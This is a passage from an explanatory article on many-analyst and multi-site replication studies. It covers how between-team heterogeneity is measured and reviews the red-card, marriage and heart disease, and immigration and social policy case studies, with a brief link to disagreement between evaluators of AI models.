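# Many-analyst and multi-site replication studies, and the disagreement to expect between evaluators of one AI model

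## How disagreement between teams is measured

Many-analyst studies and multi-site replications both measure how much a scientific result depends on who produced it. In a many-analyst study, organisers give independent research teams the same dataset and question, keep the teams from conferring, and compare their answers. In a multi-site replication, many laboratories run the same protocol, each on participants it recruits itself. Psychologists, economists, ecologists and brain-imaging researchers have all run studies of this sort. Their results are relevant to the newer question of how much organisations' findings should differ when each tests the same artificial intelligence (AI) model in its own way.

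Comparing experts' independent work is older than the statistics now used to measure their disagreement. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from 1857, when the Royal Asiatic Society asked four scholars to independently translate an Assyrian inscription that none of them had seen. The translations matched almost perfectly, which reassured the Society that the language had been deciphered. In a modern case, two groups of surgeons used the same records to study whether a retrieval bag reduces infections after keyhole removal of the appendix, but they chose different patients, outcome measures and adjustments. One group found that the bag reduced infections and the other found that it did not. Aczel and colleagues regard both analyses as reasonable.

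In a many-analyst study, every team gets the same data, so differences between their answers come from how they analysed it. In a multi-site replication, laboratories follow the same protocol, usually including the same analysis, but test different participants. An estimate from any finite sample is somewhat off because of chance. This is called sampling error, and its standard deviation is the standard error. Each laboratory has its own sampling error, whereas teams analysing one dataset share most of theirs, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring their disagreement.

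### Analytic freedom, multiverses and estimands

*The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* (Hoffmann, Schönbrodt and colleagues, 2021) describes the choices an analyst faces when studying whether eating meat increases the risk of colorectal cancer. The analyst has to decide whether "meat" covers all meat or only red or processed meat. The outcome could be colon cancer alone, or it could also include rectal cancer or even precancerous growths. Heavy meat eaters may also smoke more or exercise less than other people, so the analyst adjusts for such differences, but no rule determines which ones to include. Other candidates include body mass index, alcohol, income and vegetable consumption. The analyst then has to choose an estimation technique.

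Analytic freedom means the defensible choices open to a team: which data to keep, how to measure, which model to fit, and how to draw conclusions. Four successive two-way choices give 16 different ways to analyze a dataset. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide for researchers, describes such choices as often methodologically defensible but rarely grounded in strong theory.

One group can explore this freedom alone by running all the defensible analyses of a dataset and reporting the whole range of results. This is called a multiverse analysis, a name that Steegen et al. (2016) brought to psychology in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They took a published study of 275 women, which had found that single women were less religious at the fertile point of their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. The p-value, which is the probability of a result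 at least this extreme if there were no effect, was 0.012, well under the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. Steegen et al. listed five processing choices, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating" counts as single. These choices combined into 120 consistent datasets, and the finding was significant in 7 of them.

In *Grilling the data*, Wang, Pitre and colleagues collected the analytic choices that earlier researchers had made when studying red meat and death from any cause, and listed the defensible combinations. They used a US health and nutrition survey from 2007 to 2014, linked to death records, according to a conference abstract of the work, *Interpreting the results of observational studies*. The median hazard ratio was 0.94, meaning a death rate about 6% lower among people who ate more red meat. The middle half of the results ran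 from 0.83 to 1.05.

A many-analyst study includes the analyses that working researchers choose, whereas a multiverse includes every analysis its builder thinks defensible. In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) liken a many-analyst study to a multiverse in which each analysis is weighted by its popularity. A many-analyst study is therefore a better guide to what a second team would probably have reported, while a multiverse is better for finding results that nobody happened to look for.

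An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. "Does red meat shorten lives?" might mean how many fewer US adults would die in the next ten years if nobody ate it, or what would happen to heavy eaters if they switched to fish. Two teams with different estimands can both be right and still report different numbers. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) ask researchers to state the estimand in precise terms that exist outside any statistical model.

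This happens easily, even among careful people. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, describe five analyses of one medical treatment. Two adjust for different sets of patient characteristics and aim at the average effect in everyone. A comparison of changes over time with an untreated population gives the effect among those who received the treatment. An analysis that exploits doctors' prescribing habits gives the effect among patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see. And a comparison restricted to survivors may give no causal effect in any fixed population, because the treatment can itself change who survives. All five would print a number in the same units under the same label. García Meixide and Ríos Insua split the gap between what an analysis measures and the quantity of scientific interest into two parts:

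gap = (what the analysis measures − its own target) + (its own target − the target of interest)

The left-hand bracket is error, and the right-hand bracket is the difference made by changing the question. Published estimates alone can't separate the two, because they reflect only their sum.

How much mixed estimands matter depends on what the study is for. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, agree with critics that mixed estimands make the uncertainty about an answer look larger than it is by adding uncertainty about the question. They also allow that the mixture is itself a finding if the aim is to document how researchers tackle a dataset. Both kinds of uncertainty matter to a reader deciding whether to trust a single published result, since its authors also had to pick an estimand, perhaps without noticing. Organisers who want to isolate the analysis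 can fix the estimand beforehand. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), which uses AI agents instead of human teams, each agent receives a pre-specified estimand along with the data and the hypothesis.

### The random-effects model

To put a number on disagreement, researchers borrow a model from meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies. Each team reports an effect size, a number for how large an effect is. The random-effects model treats that number as a sum:

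team's estimate = average effect + team deviation + sampling error

The team deviations have variance τ² (tau squared), the between-team variance. Sampling error has variance σ² (sigma squared), so σ is the standard error a team would report with its estimate. If every laboratory in a multi-site replication could recruit unlimited participants, σ would shrink to zero, but the results would still differ, with standard deviation τ.

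Whether a given τ is large depends partly on what it sits beside. The heterogeneity factor H compares the total uncertainty with the sampling part alone:

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

H is the factor by which a researcher must multiply a standard error to include between-team variance. At H = 1 there is none, and at H = 2 an honest confidence interval is twice as wide as the printed one. A related and more common statistic is I², the share of the total variance that lies between teams:

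I² = τ² / (σ² + τ²), so that H = 1 / √(1 − I²)

Meta-analysts often call I² values of 25%, 50% and 75% small, medium and large. These correspond to H of 1.15, 1.41 and 2.00.

Holzmeister and colleagues calculate how doubling H from 1 to 2 would affect the credibility of a single study. They assume that 30% of the hypotheses in a field are true and that a study has a 90% chance of detecting a true one. With H = 1, a significant result makes the hypothesis 88.5% likely to be true. With H = 2, the figure falls to 49.2% if the hypothesis is meant to hold on average across the possible populations, designs and analyses. A researcher who claims only that it holds for the population, design and analysis in the study can keep the narrower interval, but most readers want to know whether it holds more widely.

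The same paper divides heterogeneity, the variation in results beyond sampling error, into three kinds according to its source:

- Population heterogeneity comes from who is in the sample. Researchers isolate it by running one design and one analysis on samples from different populations, as in a multi-site replication.
- Design heterogeneity comes from how a study puts the hypothesis to the test. Isolating it takes a single pool of participants, whom the organisers assign at random to different study designs and then analyse in the same way.
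- Analytical heterogeneity comes from how a team treats the data once it has them. Many-analyst studies aim at this kind.

If the three sources add up without interacting, τ² is the sum of the population, design and analytical variances. An ordinary study with one sample, one design and one analysis is exposed to all three, and its reported standard error covers none of them. The population variance can drop out when the sample represents the population the researcher cares about. In non-experimental studies, such as those using survey or hospital records, design and analysis are hard to separate, and Holzmeister and colleagues count every decision after the choice of raw data as analytical.

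### Five estimates, from five samples or from one

Suppose five laboratories run the same protocol and report effects of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 in Cohen's d (the difference between two groups in standard deviations), each with a standard error of 0.10. The mean is 0.30. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.10, and dividing by four, one less than the number of sites, gives a variance of 0.025. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of 0.10², or 0.010. The remaining 0.015 is the estimate of τ², so τ is about 0.12. H is the square root of 0.025/0.010, about 1.58, and I² is 0.015/0.025, or 60%.

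Five laboratories are too few to estimate τ precisely. The Q-profile method, which Holzmeister and colleagues also use for their intervals, gives a 95% interval for τ from 0 to about 0.44. So the laboratories may all have measured the same effect, or their true effects may differ more than their estimates do.

H and I² also change with sample size, even when the disagreement between laboratories stays the same. If τ² stays at 0.015 and every laboratory has four times as many participants, the standard error halves to 0.05, I² rises to 86% and H rises to 2.65. With a quarter of the original participants, I² drops to 27%. For this reason, *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I² in Meta-Analysis* recommends also reporting τ, which is on the scale of the outcome, and warns against treating the customary I² thresholds as decision rules. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* notes that an I² of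 90% is compatible with effects that are all large and beneficial and also with effects that range from beneficial to harmful. However, only about 26% of the meta-analyses covered by *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* report τ or τ².

Now suppose that the same five estimates, with the same standard errors, came from five teams that analysed one shared dataset. If that sample happened to contain unusually responsive people, all five estimates would be too high together. This sampling error shifts the mean but barely changes the differences between teams, so it cannot explain why one team reports 0.10 and another 0.50. Nearly all of the variance of 0.025 is therefore between-team variance, and subtracting 0.010 for sampling error, as in the multi-site case, would understate it.

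| | Five sites, separate participants | Five teams, one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the estimates | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Sampling variance to subtract | 0.010 | about 0 |
| τ | 0.12 | about 0.16 |
| H | 1.58 | about 1.87 |
| I² | 60% | about 71% |

Teams rarely use identical rows and variables, so their sampling errors are not identical. If the sampling errors of any two teams have correlation ρ (rho), the expected variance of the estimates is τ² + (1 − ρ)σ², where τ² is the between-team variance and σ² is the sampling variance of each estimate. The standard calculation sets ρ to zero and so understates τ² by ρσ². Readers can seldom work out ρ from published summaries, because estimating it requires rerunning every team's code on resampled data.

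Researchers disagree about how to interpret the standard model's estimates for many-analyst data. Holzmeister and colleagues fit the model and call the resulting τ and H lower bounds. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies*, write that it "may still yield a valid estimate" of the variation between analysts, and they keep its τ in their own method. The algebra favours the lower-bound reading, as one of their examples shows. In a study of marriage and heart disease, 16 teams had chosen various sets of variables to adjust for. When the organisers applied those sets to the same data, the relative risk for people who had never married ranged from 1.10 to 1.16. The standard model returned a τ of exactly zero, with a confidence interval containing only zero. Estimates from independent samples would have varied more than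 that by chance alone, so the model attributed none of the variation to the analysts. Yet the choice of variables changed the estimate by up to 0.06. That is small enough that the practical conclusion, that adjustment mattered little, still holds, but a τ of zero overstates the agreement.

Bartoš and colleagues are right about the average. In the example, the standard error of the mean is about 0.07 for five laboratories with separate samples and about 0.12 for five teams sharing one dataset. Even a thousand teams could not reduce it below 0.10, because that much error comes from the shared sample. Pooling results from the same data requires different methods, which Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025) develop for brain images in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*.

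Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is also unreliable when teams share data. García Meixide and Ríos Insua point out that the variance of a difference between two estimates is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. The teams that reported 0.30 and 0.40 have 95% intervals of about 0.10 to 0.50 and 0.20 to 0.60, which overlap substantially. If the teams had used separate samples, the gap of 0.10 would be only 0.7 standard errors. With one dataset and a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, the gap is 2.2 standard errors, so the two analyses are probably measuring different things.

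Agreement between teams calls for the same caution, because no measure of spread can detect a mistake that all the teams make, such as leaving out the same unrecorded variable. If the mistake shifts all five estimates by the same amount, the differences between them don't change.

### Range, standard deviation and the share of significant results

Reports of many-analyst studies often lead with a range or with the percentage of teams that found a significant effect. For the five estimates above, the range is 0.40 and the highest is five times the lowest, which makes the disagreement look very large. The standard deviation is 0.16, about half the mean. Four of the five estimates are significant, which makes the teams seem to mostly agree. Only the estimate of 0.10 is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

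The share of significant results is the least reliable of these summaries because it depends on the standard error as well as the estimates. If the five estimates stay the same but the standard error rises to 0.25, only one team in five has a significant result. If it falls to 0.04, all five do. The teams disagree about the size of the effect by the same amount in each case. The range has a different problem because it grows with the number of teams. If estimates follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 2.3 standard deviations for five teams and about 5 for a hundred, so a larger study will seem to show more disagreement even when its teams are no further apart. The standard deviation does not grow in this way, though one extreme estimate can inflate it.

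In the red-meat multiverse, the apparent level of disagreement depends on how the results are summarized. Wang and colleagues found that 48 of the roughly 1,200 analyses, or 3.97%, were significant. By that measure, nearly all the analyses showed no clear effect. Of the 48, however, 40 linked red meat to lower mortality and 8 to higher mortality, so a researcher looking for a publishable result could have found one in either direction. The hazard ratios are compatible with a modest benefit or a slight harm.

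Counts of 40 against 8 do not mean that a benefit is five times as likely as a harm. Rohrer and colleagues pass on a warning about this "illusion of probability". A result may turn up often in a multiverse only because of which options its builders listed, and some of those options may be worse than others. The analyses are also not independent, because all 1,200 used the same survey and anything unusual about the people in that sample affects them all.

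## Twenty-nine teams and the football red cards

The best-known many-analyst study is about football referees. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. A red card sends a player off and leaves his team one player short for the rest of the match. In the lowest of the 29 estimates, dark-skinned players were slightly less likely to get a red card. In the highest, their odds of getting one were almost three times those of light-skinned players. Researchers have since given the same data to AI agents.

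The data came from a sports statistics company and covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13. Each of the 146,028 rows paired a player with a referee he had met in his career up to June 2014, and gave the number of matches they had in common and the number of red cards the referee had shown him. Two raters who did not know the research question scored skin tone on a five-point scale from photographs, which were available for 1,586 of the players. The organisers rescaled the scores to run from 0 (very light) to 1 (very dark). The file also included each player's position, height and weight, and the referee's country. It gave the player's age, club and league only at the time the organisers collected the data, which could be years after a red card.

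The organisers recruited through Twitter and academic blogs. Thirty-three teams sent in a first analysis, and 29 stayed to the end. Those 29 teams had 61 members, 38 of whom had doctorates. Each team first worked alone. It then received comments on its method from about five other teams, which had not seen its results, and could revise its analysis. The teams saw everyone's results only after this second round, and then argued about them by email. Finally, members with experience of a technique reviewed the analyses that used it. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that the early feedback should, if anything, have brought the teams closer to agreement.

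They converted every result to an odds ratio, here the odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin divided by the odds for a player with very light skin. A value of 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Players get roughly 4 red cards per 1,000 appearances, so the median amounts to about one extra card per 1,000. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect. All the teams accounted for the number of matches, but they used 21 different combinations of other covariates, the variables an analyst adjusts for. Player position was the only one used in more than half of the analyses, and three teams used none.

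### How a choice moved the estimate

Seven of the 29 analyses show how differently the teams worked:

| Team | Method | Covariates | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Zero-inflated Poisson regression | 2 | 0.89 (0.49–1.60) |
| 10 | Multilevel regression | 3 | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) |
| 1 | Ordinary least squares | 7 | 1.18 (0.95–1.41) |
| 4 | Spearman (rank) correlation | 3 | 1.21 (1.20–1.21) |
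| 5 | Generalized linear mixed model | 0 | 1.38 (1.10–1.75) |
| 21 | Tobit regression | 3 | 2.88 (1.03–11.47) |
| 27 | Poisson regression | 1 | 2.93 (0.11–78.66) |

The split between the twenty teams with a significant effect and the nine without is a poor guide to what the teams believed they had found. The supplements to the manuscript version, *Many analysts, one dataset* by Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, include each team's one-sentence summary of its findings. Teams 4 and 10 both count among the twenty because their intervals exclude 1. Team 4, with an odds ratio of 1.21, saw "no meaningful effect of skin tone", while Team 10, with 1.03, concluded that referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Team 1 is among the nine, but it reported "small amounts of referee bias", while doubting that its analysis could show a cause.

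One of the two extreme estimates owes its size largely to the conversion. Team 21 used Tobit regression, a method for outcomes that pile up at a limit such as zero, and reported a coefficient of 0.28. Silberzahn and colleagues explain that they treated standardized regression coefficients as correlations. The usual formulas turn a correlation r into Cohen's d and then into an odds ratio (OR):

d = 2r / √(1 − r²), and ln(OR) = πd / √3

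With r = 0.28, d is 0.58 and the odds ratio is 2.88, which matches the table. But a Tobit coefficient is on the scale of an unobserved variable behind the outcome, so it is not a correlation between skin tone and red cards. The same conversion turned Team 10's coefficient of 0.01 into an odds ratio of 1.03. Some of the gap between the two teams' results therefore came from the conversion, which was done after they had submitted their work.

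Team 27's estimate is the largest, but its interval ranges from dark-skinned players getting a ninth as many red cards as light-skinned players to getting 79 times as many. The team did not account for the same players and referees recurring throughout the data. That omission usually makes an interval too narrow, so something else must have gone wrong to make this one so wide. Like Team 27, Team 13 used a Poisson model with one covariate, but it accounted for the repetition and got 1.41 (1.13–1.75).

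Without Teams 21 and 27, the estimates run from 0.89 to 1.71, and their standard deviation falls from 0.45 to 0.18. The same two teams inflate the heterogeneity factor H for this study. More than half of the 29 estimates lie between 1.21 and 1.39.

Whether a team adjusted for a player's club also mattered. Team 5 adjusted for nothing and found an odds ratio of 1.38. Team 1 compared players within the same club, league and position, among other things, and found 1.18, which was not significant. If dark-skinned players are more often at clubs whose players get many red cards, comparing players within clubs removes that part of the difference. The two teams also used different models, so their results alone don't show how much adjusting for club mattered. However, a later reanalysis that systematically varied the covariates found that including club lowered the odds ratio by 0.12 on average.

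The leader of Team 10 noticed the pattern during the email discussion. Players change clubs, and the file gave only the latest one, so a red card from 2008 might count against a club the player joined in 2013. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used club or league to rerun their models without those variables, then let each team decide which version to keep. Daniel Molden, a co-author, objected to giving teams that choice. Molden argued that using the variables was a major mistake, not a defensible option, because 150 to 200 players per league moved each year. The published spread therefore includes some analyses that at least one participant considered wrong.

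### Beliefs, expertise and peer ratings

Team leaders seem to have adjusted their beliefs to their results more than the reverse. The organisers asked each leader four times how likely it was that referees favour light-skinned players. The answers given before anyone saw the data correlated only weakly with the final estimates (0.14, interval −0.25 to 0.49), while the answers given with the final reports correlated at 0.43. With only 29 teams, a moderate influence of prior belief remains possible. By the end, 78% of the analysts agreed that there was a positive relationship of unknown cause, but they were much less willing to attribute it to referee bias.

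The teams' expertise explained little of the variation in their estimates. Silberzahn and colleagues used qualifications, teaching and publications to sort the teams into a more expert group of nine and a less expert group of twenty. The median odds ratio was 1.39 in the more expert group and 1.30 in the other, but the estimates were equally scattered in both. Peer ratings did no better at first sight, since the correlation between reviewers' confidence in an analysis and its odds ratio was −0.03 in the final review.

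That correlation tests whether well-rated analyses gave larger or smaller estimates, so it would be near zero even if poorly rated analyses were scattered widely on both sides of the rest. In *One data set, many analysts*, Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) looked at the scatter instead. The standard deviation of the odds ratios was 0.01 among teams with the highest confidence score, 5, and 0.51 among teams scoring 3 or less. They take this as evidence that expertise leads to agreement.

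The pattern is real but weaker than it looks from the two numbers. The upper ends of the intervals in the lowest group have a standard deviation of 21.41, which is possible only if the group includes Team 27, whose estimate of 2.93 will account for much of the 0.51. The scores also appear to come from the final review, when everyone already knew the results, so reviewers may have trusted an analysis less because its answer was odd. And if confidence is taken as a proxy for expertise, the pattern conflicts with the more direct measure of expertise, on which experts disagreed as much as anyone. It is safer to conclude that colleagues who know a technique can pick out some of the analyses that have gone wrong.

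### Four readings of one question

Two sociologists at LMU Munich reanalysed the data in 2021 and blamed the question. From the teams' reports they identified four ways of reading it:

- Do dark-skinned players get more red cards? This asks for a simple comparison, without covariates.
- Do referees treat players differently because of their skin tone? This requires adjusting for other reasons for a red card, such as playing in defence.
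- What predicts red cards, and is skin tone among the predictors? Here an analyst picks whatever variables improve the prediction.
- What might an unusual method turn up? Some teams seem to have tried unorthodox techniques because they knew that others would cover the standard ones.

The teams' emails, which Kummerfeld and Jones quote, support the first two. One team assumed that the question was whether dark-skinned players get more red cards "solely because they have darker skin". Another left out player position on purpose, because for a descriptive statement "it does not matter why a player ends up getting more red cards". The organisers had encouraged both readings. In their public project description, they cited research on racial prejudice but also warned that the data could not be used to identify causes.

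The sociologists could not classify most of the teams with confidence, so they did not directly measure how much of the spread came from the different readings. They chose the second reading, racial bias, and ran a multiverse analysis of it. Age, height and weight could each be absent, linear or quadratic. Position could be absent or coded in 5 or 12 categories. The models could include club, country or neither, and could include or omit the player's share of victories. These choices gave 3⁵ × 2 = 486 logistic regressions. They excluded goals scored, because a player who has been sent off can't score. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original 1.31, but the standard deviation was 0.06 instead of 0.45. Every estimate was above 1.

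The contrast between 0.45 and 0.06 overstates the effect of a shared reading of the question. Two odd estimates produce most of the 0.45, and 0.18 is a fairer starting point. All 486 models in the multiverse also used the same type of regression on data that one team had prepared in one way, whereas human teams choose different models and make coding errors, as the sociologists acknowledge. A better comparison is with the ten original teams that the sociologists were sure had been studying racial bias. Those teams made their own analytic choices, and their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10. A shared reading therefore seems to bring results closer together, although teams that state their question clearly may also be more careful in other ways.

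The multiverse also contains evidence against part of the argument. Some of the 486 models had no covariates, so they correspond to the first, descriptive reading of the question, yet their estimates fell within the same narrow range. In these data, confusing description with racial bias hardly changes the estimate. The search for predictors and the taste for unusual methods remain as explanations, but using an ill-fitting model is hard to describe as answering a different question.

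Fixing the question also had little effect on how often results were significant. In the multiverse, 68% of the estimates were significant, compared with 69% of the teams' estimates in the original study.

Agreement did not guarantee a correct answer. The sociologists calculated that an unrecorded variable correlated at 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would be enough to make a typical estimate non-significant. Minutes played is one candidate. They also found that darker-skinned players received fewer yellow cards, which fits poorly with a general bias among referees. They concluded that better data would probably show no racial bias in red cards, even though all their models had pointed towards it.

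### Is a vague question a flaw in the study?

The ambiguity of the question is a flaw if the aim is to learn how much uncertainty analysis adds to the answer to a fixed question. The sociologists add that researchers writing an ordinary article at least state whether they are describing, explaining or predicting, and have to get past reviewers who can insist on changes. Some of the red-card teams said they would never have submitted their analysis to a journal.

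But the organisers asked a more definite question than many researchers start with. They fixed the outcome as red cards, though they could have asked about bias in referees' decisions generally and let each team choose what to count. The sociologists themselves concede that published articles often specify their research question only vaguely. Kummerfeld and Jones treat making a broad question mathematically precise as a step in the analysis, and perhaps the most neglected one. Anyone estimating how far a second team's published answer might differ from the first should include that step, because the second team would have to take it too.

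The red-card study doesn't show that the spread is unavoidable. Kummerfeld and Jones point to an experiment by van Dongen and colleagues in which four expert teams answered two clear questions using very different statistical methods and reached similar conclusions. However, one dataset was a table with four cells and the other had 13 pairs of values, so the teams had little room to differ however the questions were worded.

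### A clearer question about marriage and heart disease

A study with a more precise question and complicated data is a better test. Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, asked 16 groups, most of them in Germany, "Does marital status influence the incidence of cardiovascular disease?" The wording specified a comparison between people who had never married and people living with a spouse, and the organisers defined the disease outcome. They meant "influence" to signal a causal question. Incidence means new cases, so they expected analysts to follow healthy people over time. All the groups used data from a survey of older Europeans, many of whom were interviewed repeatedly between 2004 and 2017.

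The estimates ranged from 0.72 to 1.31, where values above 1 mean a higher risk for people who never married. Ten groups ran longitudinal analyses, which follow people over time, and got 0.95 to 1.31. The other six ran wholly or partly cross-sectional analyses, which count who already has the disease at the time of an interview, and got 0.72 to 1.02.

To find the cause, one team changed a single feature at a time, keeping the definitions, covariates and regression method the same. It began with a cross-sectional analysis of 22,984 people in the first wave of interviews, adjusted for age, sex and education. The relative risk was 0.76, which made staying single look protective. It was still 0.76 after the team dropped everyone without follow-up data. The team then removed people who already had the disease and counted new cases among the remaining 15,449. The relative risk rose to 1.10, with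 an interval from 0.97 to 1.26.

Kowall and colleagues suggest that differences in survival explain the reversal. Never-married men are more likely than married men to die after a heart attack or stroke, and surveys don't include men who have already died. A cross-sectional analysis therefore misses more cases among never-married men, which makes marriage look harmful.

Other choices had much less effect. The relative risk ranged only from 1.10 to 1.16 across the groups' 14 sets of covariates, which contained between zero and eleven variables. It ranged from 1.10 to 1.23 across combinations of five disease definitions and two ways of handling people whose marital status changed. This fits the view that researchers mostly agree once they are estimating the same thing, and Kowall and colleagues conclude that the groups had different estimands.

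Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, are less satisfied. They write that the new question was less ambiguous than the one about referees, but still somewhat ambiguous. One group decided that it was not a causal question and adjusted for nothing. They also complain that Kowall and colleagues never say exactly how the estimands differed. The survival explanation suggests another possibility: both kinds of analysis may have tried to estimate the effect of marriage, but the deaths violated an assumption behind the cross-sectional kind. In García Meixide and Ríos Insua's terms, the gap would then be error rather than a change of question. The word "incidence" supports this view, because a count of existing cases among survivors does not measure how often new ones occur.

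The covariates may have had a small effect because there is little confounding, meaning few other differences between married and single people that also affect their hearts. Or, as Rohrer and colleagues point out, there may be so much confounding that even the longest list of covariates fails to remove it, in which case all the adjusted estimates are wrong. They add that the difference between 1.10 and 1.16 could count as substantial. It looks small here only in comparison with the sampling error and the reversal between the two types of study.

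Rohrer and colleagues think that many analysts lack the skill of stating an estimand precisely and finding a model that can recover it. Half of the 16 groups in the marriage study gave no reason for their choice of covariates. Among the rest, one relied on gut feeling, and the three that drew causal diagrams drew quite different ones. Kowall and colleagues recommend that future organisers word their questions even more rigorously. Better wording would help, but the question already included the word "incidence", and six of the 16 groups still did not run the strictly longitudinal analysis it called for.

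## Seventy-three teams on immigration and support for social policy

The red-card study left much of the spread in its results unexplained, partly because the organisers knew only what each team chose to report. In a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to record every analytic decision to find out which ones drove the results. They asked 161 researchers in 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The answers differed widely, and the recorded decisions accounted for almost none of the variation. Critics have since questioned how much the teams really disagreed. In 2026 one of the organisers went back to the data and reported that the analysts' politics had influenced their results, which started a second dispute.

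The data came from the International Social Survey Program, which asks people whether the government should be responsible for jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment support, housing and reducing income differences. The organisers supplied up to five waves of the survey from 31 countries, collected between 1985 and 2016. They added two measures of immigration, immigrants' share of the population (the stock) and the net change in it (the flow).

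Each team began by reproducing part of a well-known 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had mostly found no effect. The team then designed the models it considered ideal and submitted its plan before running them. The organisers promised everyone co-authorship whatever the results, so nobody needed a striking finding. Of the participants, 83% had taught data analysis, and 70% had published on the topic or on a relevant method. The organisers checked every team's code, and some teams changed their results after the organisers found mistakes. All the teams could revise their models after seeing everyone else's results, but none volunteered to.

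One team concluded from preliminary tests that the data could not reliably test the hypothesis, and stopped there. Another team's models produced no numerical results. The other 71 teams submitted 1,253 models, between 1 and 124 each. Most submitted at least 12, because they analysed each of the six survey questions once with the stock of immigrants and once with the flow. With every team weighted equally, about 25% of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts. About 17% were positive and significant, and 58% were not significant.

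The teams also stated their conclusions in words. Sixteen of them gave separate conclusions for stock and flow, which brought the total to 89. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these (60.7%), supported it in 23 (25.8%) and judged that the data could not test it in 12 (13.5%). (The article mistakenly gives 28.5% for the supporting conclusions.) Each team decided for itself what counted as support or rejection. "Reject" generally meant that the results were inconclusive or consistent with no effect, so a team that rejected the hypothesis and one that called it untestable may have had similar results.

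### What "unexplained" means

Breznau and colleagues identified 166 decisions behind the models, including the choice of survey question, countries, years and type of regression. The 166 also included characteristics of the teams, such as their expertise and their attitudes to immigration. No two models were identical. Breznau and colleagues then treated the 1,253 estimates as data and tried to predict them from the 107 decisions that at least three teams had made. They used a multilevel regression, which separates the variation among one team's models from the variation between teams. They had too few teams to include all 107 decisions at once, so they added them in groups and kept those that improved the prediction. Their preferred regression contained 18 variables.

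That regression left unexplained 95.2% of the total variance in the estimates and 82.4% of the variance between teams. Research design accounted for 2.6% of the total variance and the researchers' characteristics for at most 1.2%. Breznau and colleagues attribute the unexplained variance to a "hidden universe" of small, idiosyncratic decisions that researchers often don't notice they are making.

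The 95.2% is "unexplained" only in the sense that 18 variables could not predict it in models that mostly added up a separate effect for each. The data and code fully determine each estimate. If using the 2016 survey raises the estimate in a model of immigrant stock but lowers it in a model of flow, its average effect may be close to zero even though the choice matters in both. Breznau and colleagues looked for such interactions between pairs of decisions in about a million regressions and could not improve on their main result, but with so few teams they could include at most seven pairs at a time.

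A simulation in the same article casts doubt on the hidden universe of unrecorded decisions. The organisers generated 2,304 models by computer and found that 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance in the models' estimates, a benchmark they say the human teams fell far short of. But a computer working through a list of specifications makes no unrecorded decisions, so the other 84% presumably came from combinations of the listed choices. A regression that leaves most of the variation in a simulation unexplained can't show that the variation among human teams comes from unrecorded decisions. A later simulation by Saltelli and colleagues, including Breznau, supports this explanation. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports that combinations of several choices explained much of the meaningful variation in that simulation, although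 no single choice explained much.

The organisers could compare researchers' characteristics with the results directly. Teams with more expertise in statistics or the topic did not get noticeably different estimates from other teams, and their own models did not agree more closely with one another. Expertise also explained little in the red-card study.

### Most of the variation was within teams

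The sociologist Per Engzell objected in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023) that the study had tested several hypotheses rather than one. He counts two measures of immigration, or four with alternative sources, and six measures of policy support. Some models compared countries with each other, and others followed changes within countries. Immigration might well affect support for housing programmes without affecting support for pensions, so Engzell thinks it would be remarkable if the results did not vary. The red-card study had the same estimand problem, but here a single team often estimated a dozen different quantities.

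Engzell also pointed out that much of the variation was within teams. Researchers routinely report how their results change from one specification to another. Brady and Finnigan did so in 2014, and their 174 estimates were also a mix of negative, positive and non-significant ones. A reader of that one paper could have seen a broad range of results without any many-analyst study.

*Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023) reports that differences between teams made up 11.2% of the total variance, which leaves 88.8% within teams. In standard deviations, the spread between teams was about 0.35 times the spread among one team's models (the square root of 11.2/88.8). Two models from the same team therefore tended to differ much more than two teams' averages did, so the range of all 1,253 estimates is a poor guide to how far apart two teams' overall results would be.

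Breznau and Rinke reply that 11.2% is not trivial and that it was the basis for broad disagreement in the conclusions. A published study usually has one main conclusion, and here 23 of these would have supported the hypothesis and 54 would have rejected it. They also say that the variation remained after their regression accounted for the different measures. That answers only part of Engzell's objection, since the regression would have missed most differences that depended on combinations of measures. But they are right that the teams disagreed in their conclusions, which matter most to readers. They concede that nobody yet knows how much a more precise hypothesis would have reduced the variation.

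The number of models per team also makes the study hard to compare with others. Holzmeister and colleagues left it out of their synthesis because teams reported several results for the same hypothesis and it was unclear which to use. If the organisers had asked every team to name one preferred estimate, the heterogeneity factor H could have been calculated in the usual way.

### Small effects and divided conclusions

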